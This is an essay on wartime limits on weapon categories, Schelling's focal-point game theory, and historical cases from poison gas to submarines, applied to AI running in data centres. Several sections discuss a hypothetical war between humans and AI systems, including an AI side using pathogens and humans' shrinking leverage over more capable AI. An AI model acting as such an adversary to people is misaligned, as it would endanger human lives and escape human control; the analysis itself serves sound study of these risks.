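# Wartime limits on weapon use, applied to AI systems and cloud-hosted software

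## The four weapon categories, limited war and AI in the cloud

Wartime limits on weapon use are rules or shared expectations under which enemies keep fighting but leave certain weapons unused, or use them only in certain ways. The best-known limits cover whole categories of weapon: poison gas, germs and nuclear bombs. Armies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets and steer drones, and the most capable AI models run in large data centres, often in many at once. It is an open question whether the categories of conventional, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons still provide usable limits for such software. The philosopher Simon Goldstein briefly raised this question in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, writing that in a hypothetical war between humans and AI systems, the familiar distinctions between weapons "may make less sense" against an enemy that exists mainly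 on the cloud.

### The four categories

A weapon category is a class of weapons that both sides in a war recognise as one kind. The usual scheme has four categories, based on what does the damage. *What to control?*, part of an online arms control course from Nonproliferation eLearning, explains that a missile's warhead can hold ordinary explosives, a nuclear device, or a chemical or biological agent. The missile's category therefore depends on its payload rather than its appearance.

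Conventional weapons work by blast, heat, flying metal or impact. An artillery shell, for instance, is a metal casing filled with explosive, which breaks the casing into fragments when it detonates. No treaty bans the category as a whole, and armies use conventional weapons in every war. Separate treaties cover particular types. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area.

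Chemical weapons harm the body through the toxic action of a chemical. Chlorine, for example, makes the lungs fill with fluid, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy their stocks.

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, or the toxins that organisms produce. *What are Biological Weapons?*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), includes weapons used against animals and plants as well as people. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making, keeping and transferring them.

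Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei and do damage by blast, heat and radiation. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima in 1945. The main agreement on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is meant to stop more states from getting them and commits its members to the goal of disarmament.

The boundaries of the categories are not always clear. A toxin such as ricin counts as both a chemical and a biological weapon, and chlorine is an ordinary industrial product until someone intends to hurt people with it. More important for AI, chemical and biological weapons act on living things, while conventional and nuclear weapons also destroy objects. Only conventional and nuclear weapons can therefore damage a computer directly, although all four kinds can harm the people who run it.

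### Limits on use and limits on possession

States can limit a weapon's use or its possession. A use limit lets them keep the weapon but bans firing it, either entirely or in certain ways. A possession limit bans making, keeping or transferring the weapon.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is the classic use limit. It bans gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war but does not stop states from producing or storing them. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Jean Pascal Zanders (2026) infers two further consequences from its wording. First, the parties bind themselves only "as between themselves", so the Protocol works like a contract, and once one side breaks it, the other may reply with gas or germs of its own. Second, a state remains free to use these weapons against an enemy that has not joined or is not a state, such as an insurgent group. Many governments stated these exceptions in reservations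 when they joined, but most have since withdrawn them. Most countries and legal scholars now regard the ban as customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed.

In its early decades, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. States could still stockpile gas to use in response to a gas attack.

The 189 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and they must destroy what they have or divert it to peaceful purposes, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The words "under any circumstances" mean that one state's breach does not permit another to respond with biological weapons, a possibility the Geneva Protocol left open. The main undertaking does not mention use, which the Protocol already covered, but states still treat use as a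 violation.

Limits on use and limits on possession need different kinds of checking. A breach of a use limit is usually easy to notice, because soldiers under a gas attack generally know it. Disease is an exception, since people may be unsure whether an enemy, an accident or nature caused an outbreak. Weapons held in breach of a possession limit can stay hidden in a warehouse for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has a system of verification, which lets one side check that the other is keeping the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate.

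Diplomats in the League of Nations were arguing about which point to choose as early as 1920. As Zanders recounts, the League's military advisers held that limits on making gas in peacetime would not restrict its use in war. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder than with guns because of the gases' ingredients, many of which also had commercial uses. The difficulty is worse with software. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, calls new technologies of this sort "omni-use" because the same capability serves armies, companies and private people.

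Both kinds of limit apply to nuclear weapons, but unevenly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and five of them are recognised nuclear-weapon states that still have their arsenals. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans both use and possession and has 75 full members, as allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is a full member, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Sobhan notes in *New START* (2026) that the two countries now face no limits on their stockpiles for the first time in decades.

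No nuclear-armed state has accepted a general treaty ban on using nuclear weapons, but a shared expectation still limits their use. Goldstein describes a strong default presumption against nuclear use, under which each party holds back because it predicts that the others will too.

### Limited war

Use limits belong to limited war, in which the sides choose not to use or attack some of the means, targets or territory that they could. In total war, at the other end of the scale, each side tries to incapacitate the other completely. A limited war can still be large. The Korean War killed an enormous number of people, yet China and the United States fought each other only in and around Korea, and the United States did not use its atomic bombs. In 1982 Britain and Argentina kept nearly all their fighting to the Falkland Islands and the sea around them.

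Governments make such choices about territory, weapons and the treatment of civilians. They may hold back because they expect the war to end in a settlement. In that case they are fighting to improve their bargaining position, and destroying everything would leave little to bargain over.

Such limits work only if each side notices when the other has stopped holding back. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books of 1960 and 1966 shaped the study of limited war, wrote of thresholds, which are recognisable steps in a war that both sides would notice and treat as an escalation. In a passage that Goldstein quotes, Schelling lists rivers, shorelines and "the distinction between nuclear fission and chemical combustion" as examples. The first gas shell of a campaign crosses a threshold even if it hurts nobody, whereas one more artillery shell after thousands of others does not. A very small nuclear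 bomb would still count as a nuclear attack, though it might do less damage than a heavy conventional raid. Thresholds are focal points, options that people settle on without talking because each expects the other to find them obvious.

### How AI runs in the cloud

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots and software agents is stored in one or more files. These hold the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, or more than a trillion in the largest models, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. The files do nothing until a computer loads them into the memory of specialised chips, which use the weights to process text or images through a very long series of multiplications and additions.

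The strongest models need far more memory and power than a laptop has, so companies run them in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own heavy-duty power supply and cooling. With cloud-hosted AI, a user's request travels over a network to a data centre, where a server computes the answer and sends it back. The user seldom knows which data centre handled the request, and it rarely matters, because a provider can run many identical copies of a model at once and send each request to a copy with spare capacity.

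Cloud companies divide their data centres into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres and its own power and networking, so the failure of one zone should not stop the others. Several zones, usually near a single city, form a region, and the largest companies have regions on several continents.

Bombing a data centre destroys the servers and any copies of the weights stored on them, but an identical copy elsewhere works just as well. Computing capacity is harder to replace. A company can send the weights to a new site within hours, but building and equipping a large data centre takes many months at least. If the surviving sites lack spare chips, electricity or network links, the service slows down or fails for some users even though the model is intact. Data that existed only in the destroyed building, such as a customer's records or a half-finished task, is lost.

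A model can also run on the device that uses it. Developers make smaller models for phones, vehicles and drones, and some publish the weights of large ones, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A drone with an image-recognition model on board can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link or strikes data centres. Remote-controlled weapons depend on a radio link and a human operator, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that autonomous weapons will avoid both constraints. However, a model small enough for a drone can generally do less than one that runs on racks of servers.

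### Three roles for AI in a war

AI can be a weapon or part of one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a swarm of armed, AI-guided drones that the Israeli military used in combat in May 2021, and calls it the world's first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. In these cases the AI changes who or what does the aiming, but an explosive still does the damage, so the weapon is still conventional. Software that breaks into a network and shuts it down is harder to classify, because it carries none of the four kinds of payload.

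AI can also plan or decide on the use of weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* points to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where AI increasingly helps choose targets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the graver possibility that governments might delegate the launch of nuclear weapons to AI as automation leaves less time to decide in a crisis. It also mentions recent assurances from several nations that seem to count against this. The old weapon categories still apply whether a general or a program chooses the attack, though it is less certain that a program would treat the line between them as a general does.

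Finally, AI can be a target. An attacker might fire a missile at a data centre that runs the enemy's targeting software, cut the building's power, or break in over the network to corrupt the model's weights. Goldstein adds that data centres may stand inside cities, where an attack on the machines could kill a great many people. The four categories look weakest when AI is the target, since two of them cannot affect the software and copies stored elsewhere may survive the other two.

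One system can fill more than one role. A model that picks targets for an army is used to plan attacks, and the other side also has reason to attack it. Nonproliferation eLearning says that emerging technologies such as AI are often intangible, so they escape the kind of constraint that works on other weapons. That is a fair description of a model's weights, but less so of the buildings, chips and power lines they depend on.

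### State war and human–AI war

Nearly all the evidence on these matters comes from state war, meaning war between states in which one or both use AI. Both sides have cities, soldiers and civilians that gas, germs and nuclear bombs can harm, and each may own data centres that the other could hit. If one side crosses a threshold, the other can usually retaliate in a comparable way.

A human–AI war is a hypothetical war between humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. Goldstein has in mind systems that can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. They might be one agent, a swarm of copies or something like a government. Such an enemy might have no civilians and no territory. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm it, and nuclear weapons might threaten it no more than other weapons do. Humans would still be vulnerable to every category. If the AI side refrained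 from using biological weapons, humans would have no equivalent restraint to offer in return. Goldstein fears that a war without such symmetries would escalate towards total war.

The 1925 Protocol has a similar gap, since its terms never protected an enemy that was not a state. Symmetry is much less of a concern when both sides are states, because people on both sides can still choke, fall ill and burn. The point about the cloud still applies, because anthrax is useless against a server whether the war is between two countries or against machines.

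Three questions follow, and the answers may differ between the two kinds of war. Do the old categories still apply when AI is the weapon, the planner or the target? How do shared categories help enemies limit a war? Where the old categories fail, what new ones would both sides recognise?

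## Game theory: how shared categories help enemies limit a war

Two armies may both want to keep gas out of a war but have no good way to arrange it. Enemies find it hard to talk, and a government that proposes limits may look too eager for a deal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that enemies can still reach an understanding through tacit bargaining, in which each side acts on what it thinks the other expects.

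His first example is a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Working out where she would like to wait won't help him, because she will go where she expects him to go. They have a good chance of meeting if the store has a place so obvious that each feels sure the other has thought of it too. That place is a focal point. It has to be conspicuous, and it should also be the only one of its kind, so the lost-and-found desk will not work if the store has several.

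### Focal points in experiments

Schelling tried puzzles like this on a few dozen people, whom he called an unscientific sample. When they had to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, perhaps because they lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and nearly all chose noon. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads each picked a different one.

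In a puzzle closer to war, two commanders each wanted as much land as possible without a clash, and each had to send troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. More than 60% of the people playing each commander drew their line exactly along the river. Of the 56 possible pairings among people who drew some other line, 55 would have ended in a clash. A road might have served as well, but the map had several roads and only one river.

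Schelling also tried games in which the obvious answer favoured one player. In one, players A and B each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither got anything. Heads was still the most common choice, made by 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs. Schelling took this as evidence that people will accept a worse deal when it is the only one they can coordinate on. His figures support that conclusion only modestly. If the respondents are paired at random, about 58% of pairs match, against about 76% in the version with equal prizes. B earns $1.25 on average, the same as if both players tossed coins.

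People were more willing to follow a stronger convention, alphabetical order, even when it put them at a disadvantage. Three players, each holding one of the letters A, B and C, had to write the letters in the same order, and the player whose letter came last would earn the least. Of the 16 people holding C, 14 still wrote ABC.

Later laboratory work supports this. *The Nature of Salience* (1994), by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, found that people who earned money by matching a partner's answer chose the same answers far more often than people who simply picked one. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich, found that even a tiny difference between the players' payoffs could cause large failures of coordination. This matters for war because a limit rarely suits both sides equally well.

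### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) applied the same reasoning to weapons. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length from the relevant chapter, including his contrast between two possible rules about gas. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Armies might use it only against soldiers, only in defence or only in shells. Schelling accepted that some of these rules might have made sense. But an army that cannot negotiate has to propose its rule by its actions, and an enemy who sees a cloud of gas cannot tell which rule the army has in mind. "No gas" is much easier to guess, and guessing right the first time matters a lot because a failed attempt may spoil the chance of agreeing on any limit.

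The same goes for nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not. If one bridge is a fair target, a second will soon look almost as compelling. Schelling thought all-or-none distinctions have a simplicity that differences of degree lack. He claimed only that everybody recognises these distinctions, not that they reflect some deep fact about the weapons.

In a passage that Goldstein quotes, Schelling wrote that thresholds are mostly just "there", and that "we don't make them or invent them, but only recognize them". This is a little too strong, even by Schelling's own account. States may not invent thresholds, but their actions can strengthen or weaken them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he noted that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons by using "nuclear dynamite" to move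 earth in large construction projects, while an agreement to suspend nuclear tests would strengthen it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling recalled the dispute over the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents feared that governments would be tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons were out of bounds, and that this would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war.

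### The stag hunt

Goldstein describes each side's choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its enemy.

| | Enemy fights a total war | Enemy fights a limited war |
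|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | .1, .1 | .3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, .3 | .4, .4 |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. Both sides do best if both hold back. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, so a side that expects the other to fight a total war does better to do the same. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both sides fight a limited war and one where both fight a total war. In each, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

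Which choice is better depends on how likely the enemy is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. The expected payoffs are:

- limited war: .4*p*
- total war: .3*p* + .1(1 − *p*) = .1 + .2*p*

They are equal when .4*p* = .1 + .2*p*, which gives *p* = .5. A side should keep the limit only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the enemy will keep it too.

Suppose both sides recognise a "no gas" rule and each is 80% confident that the other will follow it. For each side, restraint then has an expected value of .32 and total war .26, so both hold back. Then one army begins using tear gas to drive soldiers out of bunkers. Its commanders may not consider this gas warfare, but the enemy cannot be sure of that, and the commanders cannot be sure how the enemy sees it. If confidence drops to 40% on both sides, the expected value of restraint falls to .16 and that of total war to .18. Both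 sides abandon the limit, although their goals have not changed and both would still prefer a limited war.

One of Schelling's puzzles shows something similar on a small scale. Two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most people who tried it split the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead, because the extra information made the incomes stand out less. His players still had another simple answer available, but armies that lose a clear limit may find that the next one allows much more violence.

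The 50% figure depends on Goldstein's numbers. The confidence a side needs rises with what it would lose by holding back alone, and falls with what it would gain by matching the enemy's restraint. Both are .1 in the table. If a side lost three times as much by holding back alone, it would need 75% confidence. Limits on weapons that could decide a war in one surprise attack therefore need a clearer line than limits on weapons that do their damage slowly.

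The table also leaves out the common case in which a side sure of the enemy's restraint would do better to cheat. If breaking the limit alone yielded .5 instead of .3, total war would be the better choice at every level of confidence, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A focal point cannot solve that, because each side would know exactly where the line was and still want to cross it. Schelling wrote that any understanding about gas in the Second World War was "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use". A clear category makes such a threat easier to carry out, since both sides can tell when one of them has broken the limit.

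### Goldstein's argument about weapon categories

Goldstein's argument that the old weapon categories would be less use in a human–AI war takes only a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The weapons that humans use against each other form natural clusters, the four familiar categories.
2. A limit works best if both sides have something to lose when it breaks, so that each can answer the other in kind.
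3. AI systems may exist mainly on the cloud, where biological weapons cannot hurt them.
4. Nuclear weapons may threaten such systems no more than other weapons do.
5. The clusters therefore make less sense in a war against AI systems, and it may be far harder to coordinate on limited use of weapons.

The first two steps apply to any war. The clusters already exist. Schelling's test, which Goldstein quotes, is whether the other side can take an equivalent step or whether the step is "unavailable to the other or meaningless for it".

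In a human–AI war, the argument depends mostly on step 3. If germs and gas cannot hurt the AI side, its payoff is the same whether or not humans use them. The two-by-two table then reduces to a single choice, and only the AI side's restraint matters. Step 4 is weaker because how much a nuclear weapon adds to an attack on computers depends on the buildings, power supplies and networks involved.

The conclusion still goes further than these steps support, because immunity affects whether both sides have a reason to respect a category, not whether they can recognise it. An AI system could tell a nuclear explosion from an artillery shell as easily as a general could, and it could know that humans treat the difference as important. Lines of latitude have no physical effect on anyone, yet Schelling thought they could serve as limits because they are "on everybody's map".

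Focal points depend on what the players know about each other. Schelling remarked that people lost in a circular area might meet at its centre, but that only a mathematician would naturally look for the centre of gravity of an irregular one. An AI system that reasoned very differently from people might settle on limits that no human would think of. Today's language models have at least learned from human writing, and in simulated nuclear crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) they reasoned about commitment and credibility much as Schelling did.

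Steps 3 and 4 are much weaker in a war between states, where both sides still have people to protect. The old limits on gas, germs and nuclear weapons can therefore survive even if both armies depend heavily on AI.

The lack of any obvious category for software itself does carry over to state war. A modern army could not accept "no software". Armies already use AI for so many purposes that "no AI" would be a hard rule to start now, and an enemy hit by a strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. That leaves "some AI", which raises all the questions that Schelling raised about "some gas". In an introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter remarked that the book has limits in an age when arms include computer viruses and social media bots.

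### How much symmetry a limit needs

Goldstein doubts that tit for tat, in which each side responds in kind to the other's last action, could work between humans and AI systems. It requires a human action that corresponds to what the AI side did, and there may be none. But history suggests that the correspondence can be fairly loose.

In the Korean War the two sides kept quite different limits. The United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies, Schelling noted, did not bomb the vital port of Pusan or attack American bases in Japan, and they left American ships alone except for fire from shore batteries. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that their raids counted as coming from Korea. Each side held back in ways the other valued, and each could see the other doing so. It is less clear that either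 side thought of its limits as given in exchange for the other's.

Some limits have lasted without any threat of retaliation in kind. Apart from the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, every case of nuclear restraint that Schelling discussed in his lecture involved possible use against a country without nuclear weapons. Some of those countries had a nuclear-armed ally, but the Soviet Union faced no threat of nuclear retaliation from its opponents in Afghanistan, and it lost a long war there without using nuclear weapons. Schelling credited a tradition of non-use that had grown stronger with every year it lasted.

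In the Vietnam War, the United States bombed the North, which could not respond in kind, and this asymmetry plainly made a difference. Yet the United States did not use nuclear weapons, although the North could not have responded in kind to those either. Symmetry helps limit a war, but a strong enough tradition can partly substitute for it. Humans and AI systems would have no such tradition between them when a first war began, and no one knows whether an AI side would care about the existing one.

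Escalation can also be worse when a side cannot respond in kind. If Iraq had devastated American forces with chemical weapons in 1991, Schelling was confident that a president who decided to escalate would have used battlefield nuclear weapons, because American forces had trained to use those and traditionally despised poison. Humans attacked with a pathogen by an AI side would face a similar problem. They could bomb data centres or cut off electricity, but there is no accepted scale for how much damage to servers would match a given number of sick people. Goldstein suggests publishing such a scale in advance, an idea taken from the physicist Leo Szilard.

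Any such trade also depends on humans still having something to offer. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes two kinds of leverage: supplying things that AI systems need, such as labour and chips, and being able to make them worse off if bargaining fails. In the paper's model of how the two sides would divide resources, the hardest case is an AI that needs nothing from humans and does not care about them. A bargain can then leave humans better off than before AI only if the share of the AI's potential output they could destroy is larger than the share of resources they need to be as well off as before. If humans needed 20% of the resources, for instance, they would have to be able to destroy more than 20% of the output.

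Mohseni assumes that this destructible share shrinks as AI becomes more capable. The model is about peacetime bargains, but humans would have to use the same leverage to get a wartime limit. If that assumption is right, the best time to trade different kinds of limits is while AI systems still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run.

### Talking and repeated dealing

Governments at war can often exchange messages, and Schelling thought focal points matter even in open negotiations. Buyers and sellers settle on round numbers or split the difference, and diplomats copy the terms of earlier deals that have little logical connection with their own. Each side would usually give up a little more rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. A negotiator who retreats from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep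 going.

Schelling also gave a more formal argument. Suppose two people may divide $100 if their offers are compatible when a bell rings at midnight. Changing an offer takes time, so there is a last moment at which either can do it. At that moment each has to decide without knowing the other's final offer, so the negotiation becomes one of the silent puzzles. Either player can force this outcome by refusing to agree earlier. If the players can foresee how the silent game will end, neither has any reason to accept less during the talks than they would get in that game.

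Talking can still create a focal point. In another puzzle, one person had lost $16 and another had found it, and they could keep the money only if they wrote down compatible claims. A respected mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 people who tried the puzzle accepted those figures, though nothing obliged them to. The detailed rules of the Geneva conventions on prisoners and hospitals may have worked similarly during the Second World War. Governments had agreed on the rules beforehand, and Schelling thought that they mostly kept them in the hope that their enemies would too.

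Playing the game repeatedly reduces the temptation to cheat. In the version where a side that breaks the limit alone gets .5, cheating gains that side .1 once, compared with mutual restraint. If the enemy then responds with total war in every later round, the cheater gets .1 instead of .4 each time, a loss of .3 per round. Each side therefore does at least as well by keeping to the limit, as long as it gives the next round at least a quarter of the weight it gives the present one.

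This works only if the enemy notices the breach and can hurt the cheater in reply, though not necessarily with the same weapon. If humans can't lower the AI side's payoff, repeating the game makes no difference. Repetition also doesn't settle what counts as a breach, so the players still need a line that separates a new kind of attack from more attacks of the same kind.

Restraint also depends on whether there will be later rounds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to "tie its hands" with public promises that would be damaging to break. But a state expecting overwhelming power might gain more from breaking its promise than it would lose in reputation, and other states might then have little chance to punish it. Its leaders or their aims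 could also change once such power was within reach. Patell and Guest find credible restraint difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such an advantage, but more feasible if its rivals are unsure, as they probably would be. An unsure rival may need only some extra reassurance to decide against a preventive war.

### Objections to Goldstein's picture

Goldstein's paper appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in January 2026. Goldstein had already posted an introduction online, and readers who responded mostly attacked the paper's underlying assumptions. One objected that the paper's scenario has a single human party facing a single AI party, which seemed unlikely. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. That may be enough for a war to start, but it doesn't settle how the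 war would be limited. If some AI systems fought alongside human allies, the AI side would have people to protect, and the old limits on gas and germs could apply to it after all. A loose collection of AI systems might be unable to keep any limit, because none of them could promise restraint on behalf of the rest.

Another reader thought an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, with nobody to negotiate with. Tacit bargaining and even clear weapon categories would then be useless. A third reader rejected the assumption that "human level" covers a wide range of AI capabilities. Goldstein's argument depends on this assumption, because Goldstein accepts that strategic models of war do not apply to AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, just as they do not apply to people stepping on anthills. If AI systems pass through the human-level range quickly, humans would have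 little time to establish any limits with them.

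## The historical record: which limits on weapons held, and why

If Schelling is right, a ban on a whole category of weapon should survive a war better than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others. The two world wars are a reasonable test, because governments tried both kinds of rule on new weapons, sometimes in the same years and against the same enemy. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) traces these attempts in detail, along with others going back to ancient India.

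### Poison gas

The first attempt to keep gas out of war failed. The Hague Declaration of 1899 prohibited projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine from canisters a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

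By 1939 the rule was simpler, because the Geneva Protocol covered gas however an army delivered it, and a breach would be hard to miss. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas to retaliate with. Apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, which may have been accidental or unauthorised, the main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. The limit did not protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas in China, which had no chemical weapons, and Germany used it to murder prisoners in the Holocaust.

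Fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation, because neither side had much to gain from using gas. It had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and caused few deaths among troops with protective gear. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, but expected explosive bombs to work better against soldiers landing on the beaches. Scharre and Lamberth think the 1925 treaty helped as a focal point, but that the main difference was that governments had hoped in 1915 that gas might be decisive and now knew it would not be.

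### The bombing of cities

Britain and Germany also tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians, and this limit lasted about a year. Their bombers were to attack "military targets only", a rule that is hard to apply. Under draft rules from 1923, aircraft were not to attack a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately, though the rules allowed more bombing near the front if the target was important enough. Governments never formally adopted them. When war broke out in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities" as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw on the grounds that the city had defences. Poland made one air attack in return, on a factory.

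Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. German orders confined the air force to military and industrial targets and left decisions on "terror attacks" to Hitler. After German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, Britain began attacking oil, rail and industrial sites in Germany, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit the surrounding cities too. On 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler threatened to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

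Everyone could see where the bombs had fallen, but not whether the crew had meant to hit houses. Both sides could answer in kind, which made things worse because each believed it was only retaliating. Yet the same two enemies kept to the limit on gas, though their aircraft could have dropped it on the same cities. This is probably the best historical evidence for Schelling's view of simple categories, but it is not a clean experiment. Governments could also keep gas locked in depots, whereas restraint in bombing depended on crews finding the right target in the dark.

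### Submarines

The limit on submarines came from older rules for surface ships. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine has no room for another ship's crew and is very vulnerable on the surface. German submarines still followed the rules at first in 1914. In November Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, and in February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. Britain had also armed some of its merchant ships. It assured the United States that these ships would never fire first, but told their captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

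In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. Germany limited its submarine attacks for a time after American protests, but declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917, and the United States entered the war that April. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 restated the old rules. Hitler ordered the navy to follow them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, then relaxed the order within weeks. By then even an unarmed merchant ship could radio a submarine's position to British warships. The United States Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

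A sinking was easy to notice, but it was much harder to say who had broken the rules first, since a merchant ship with guns and orders to use them was arguably no longer civilian. In the First World War, Britain also attacked German trade mainly by blockade, while Germany attacked British trade by submarine, so neither had an obviously equivalent reply. Russia had proposed a complete ban on submarines in 1899, and Britain proposed one after the First World War, but other governments refused. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better. That is plausible, but the refusals are also a sign of how much some navies wanted submarines.

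### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the members of a treaty on particularly harmful conventional weapons banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban still allows dazzlers, which blind temporarily. No military has fielded the banned weapon, although many could build one. The rule covers any laser designed for that purpose, so new types of laser do not make it obsolete. A laser's purpose is hard to judge from the device alone, but large numbers of permanently blinded soldiers would be hard to hide, and their side could probably build similar lasers in response.

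The ban on blinding laser weapons has been easy to keep because dazzlers do much of the same job and no army had to give up a weapon it already relied on.

### The 1969 decision on biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol covered both gas and germ weapons, and American officials commonly treated the two together until Richard Nixon separated them. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to end the biological weapons programme, which cost about $300 million a year and added to the protests over Vietnam. The military chiefs did not object. They considered biological weapons of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, but wanted to keep chemical weapons to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. Outside advisers added that biological weapons were a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, so a rich country had good reason to discourage them.

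On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and restricted research to defence, such as immunisation. For chemical weapons he only repeated the promise not to use them first. The United States now had a limit on possessing biological weapons, but still only a limit on using chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but states did not agree on a similar treaty for chemical weapons until 1993.

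Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, and army scientists kept working on one of them while officials argued over which category it belonged to. In February 1970 Nixon added toxins to the ban, whether they came from an organism or a chemical process. He also exempted herbicides and riot-control agents such as tear gas, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. Herbicide use there soon ended, but the use of riot-control agents continued. President Ford restricted both in 1975.

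A government can therefore define a category on purpose. Nixon used a natural distinction between living organisms and chemicals, and he drew the line where the armed forces would lose little, exempting weapons they were still using. A clear definition did not make violations easy to detect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention while secretly building a huge new biological weapons programme, which lasted into the 1990s.

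### Nuclear weapons in Korea

Nuclear weapons had no special status in 1945. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) quotes the American war secretary, Henry Stimson, who considered the atomic bomb "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. Bombers had already burned down whole cities, and most officials saw the new bomb as an extension of that bombing.

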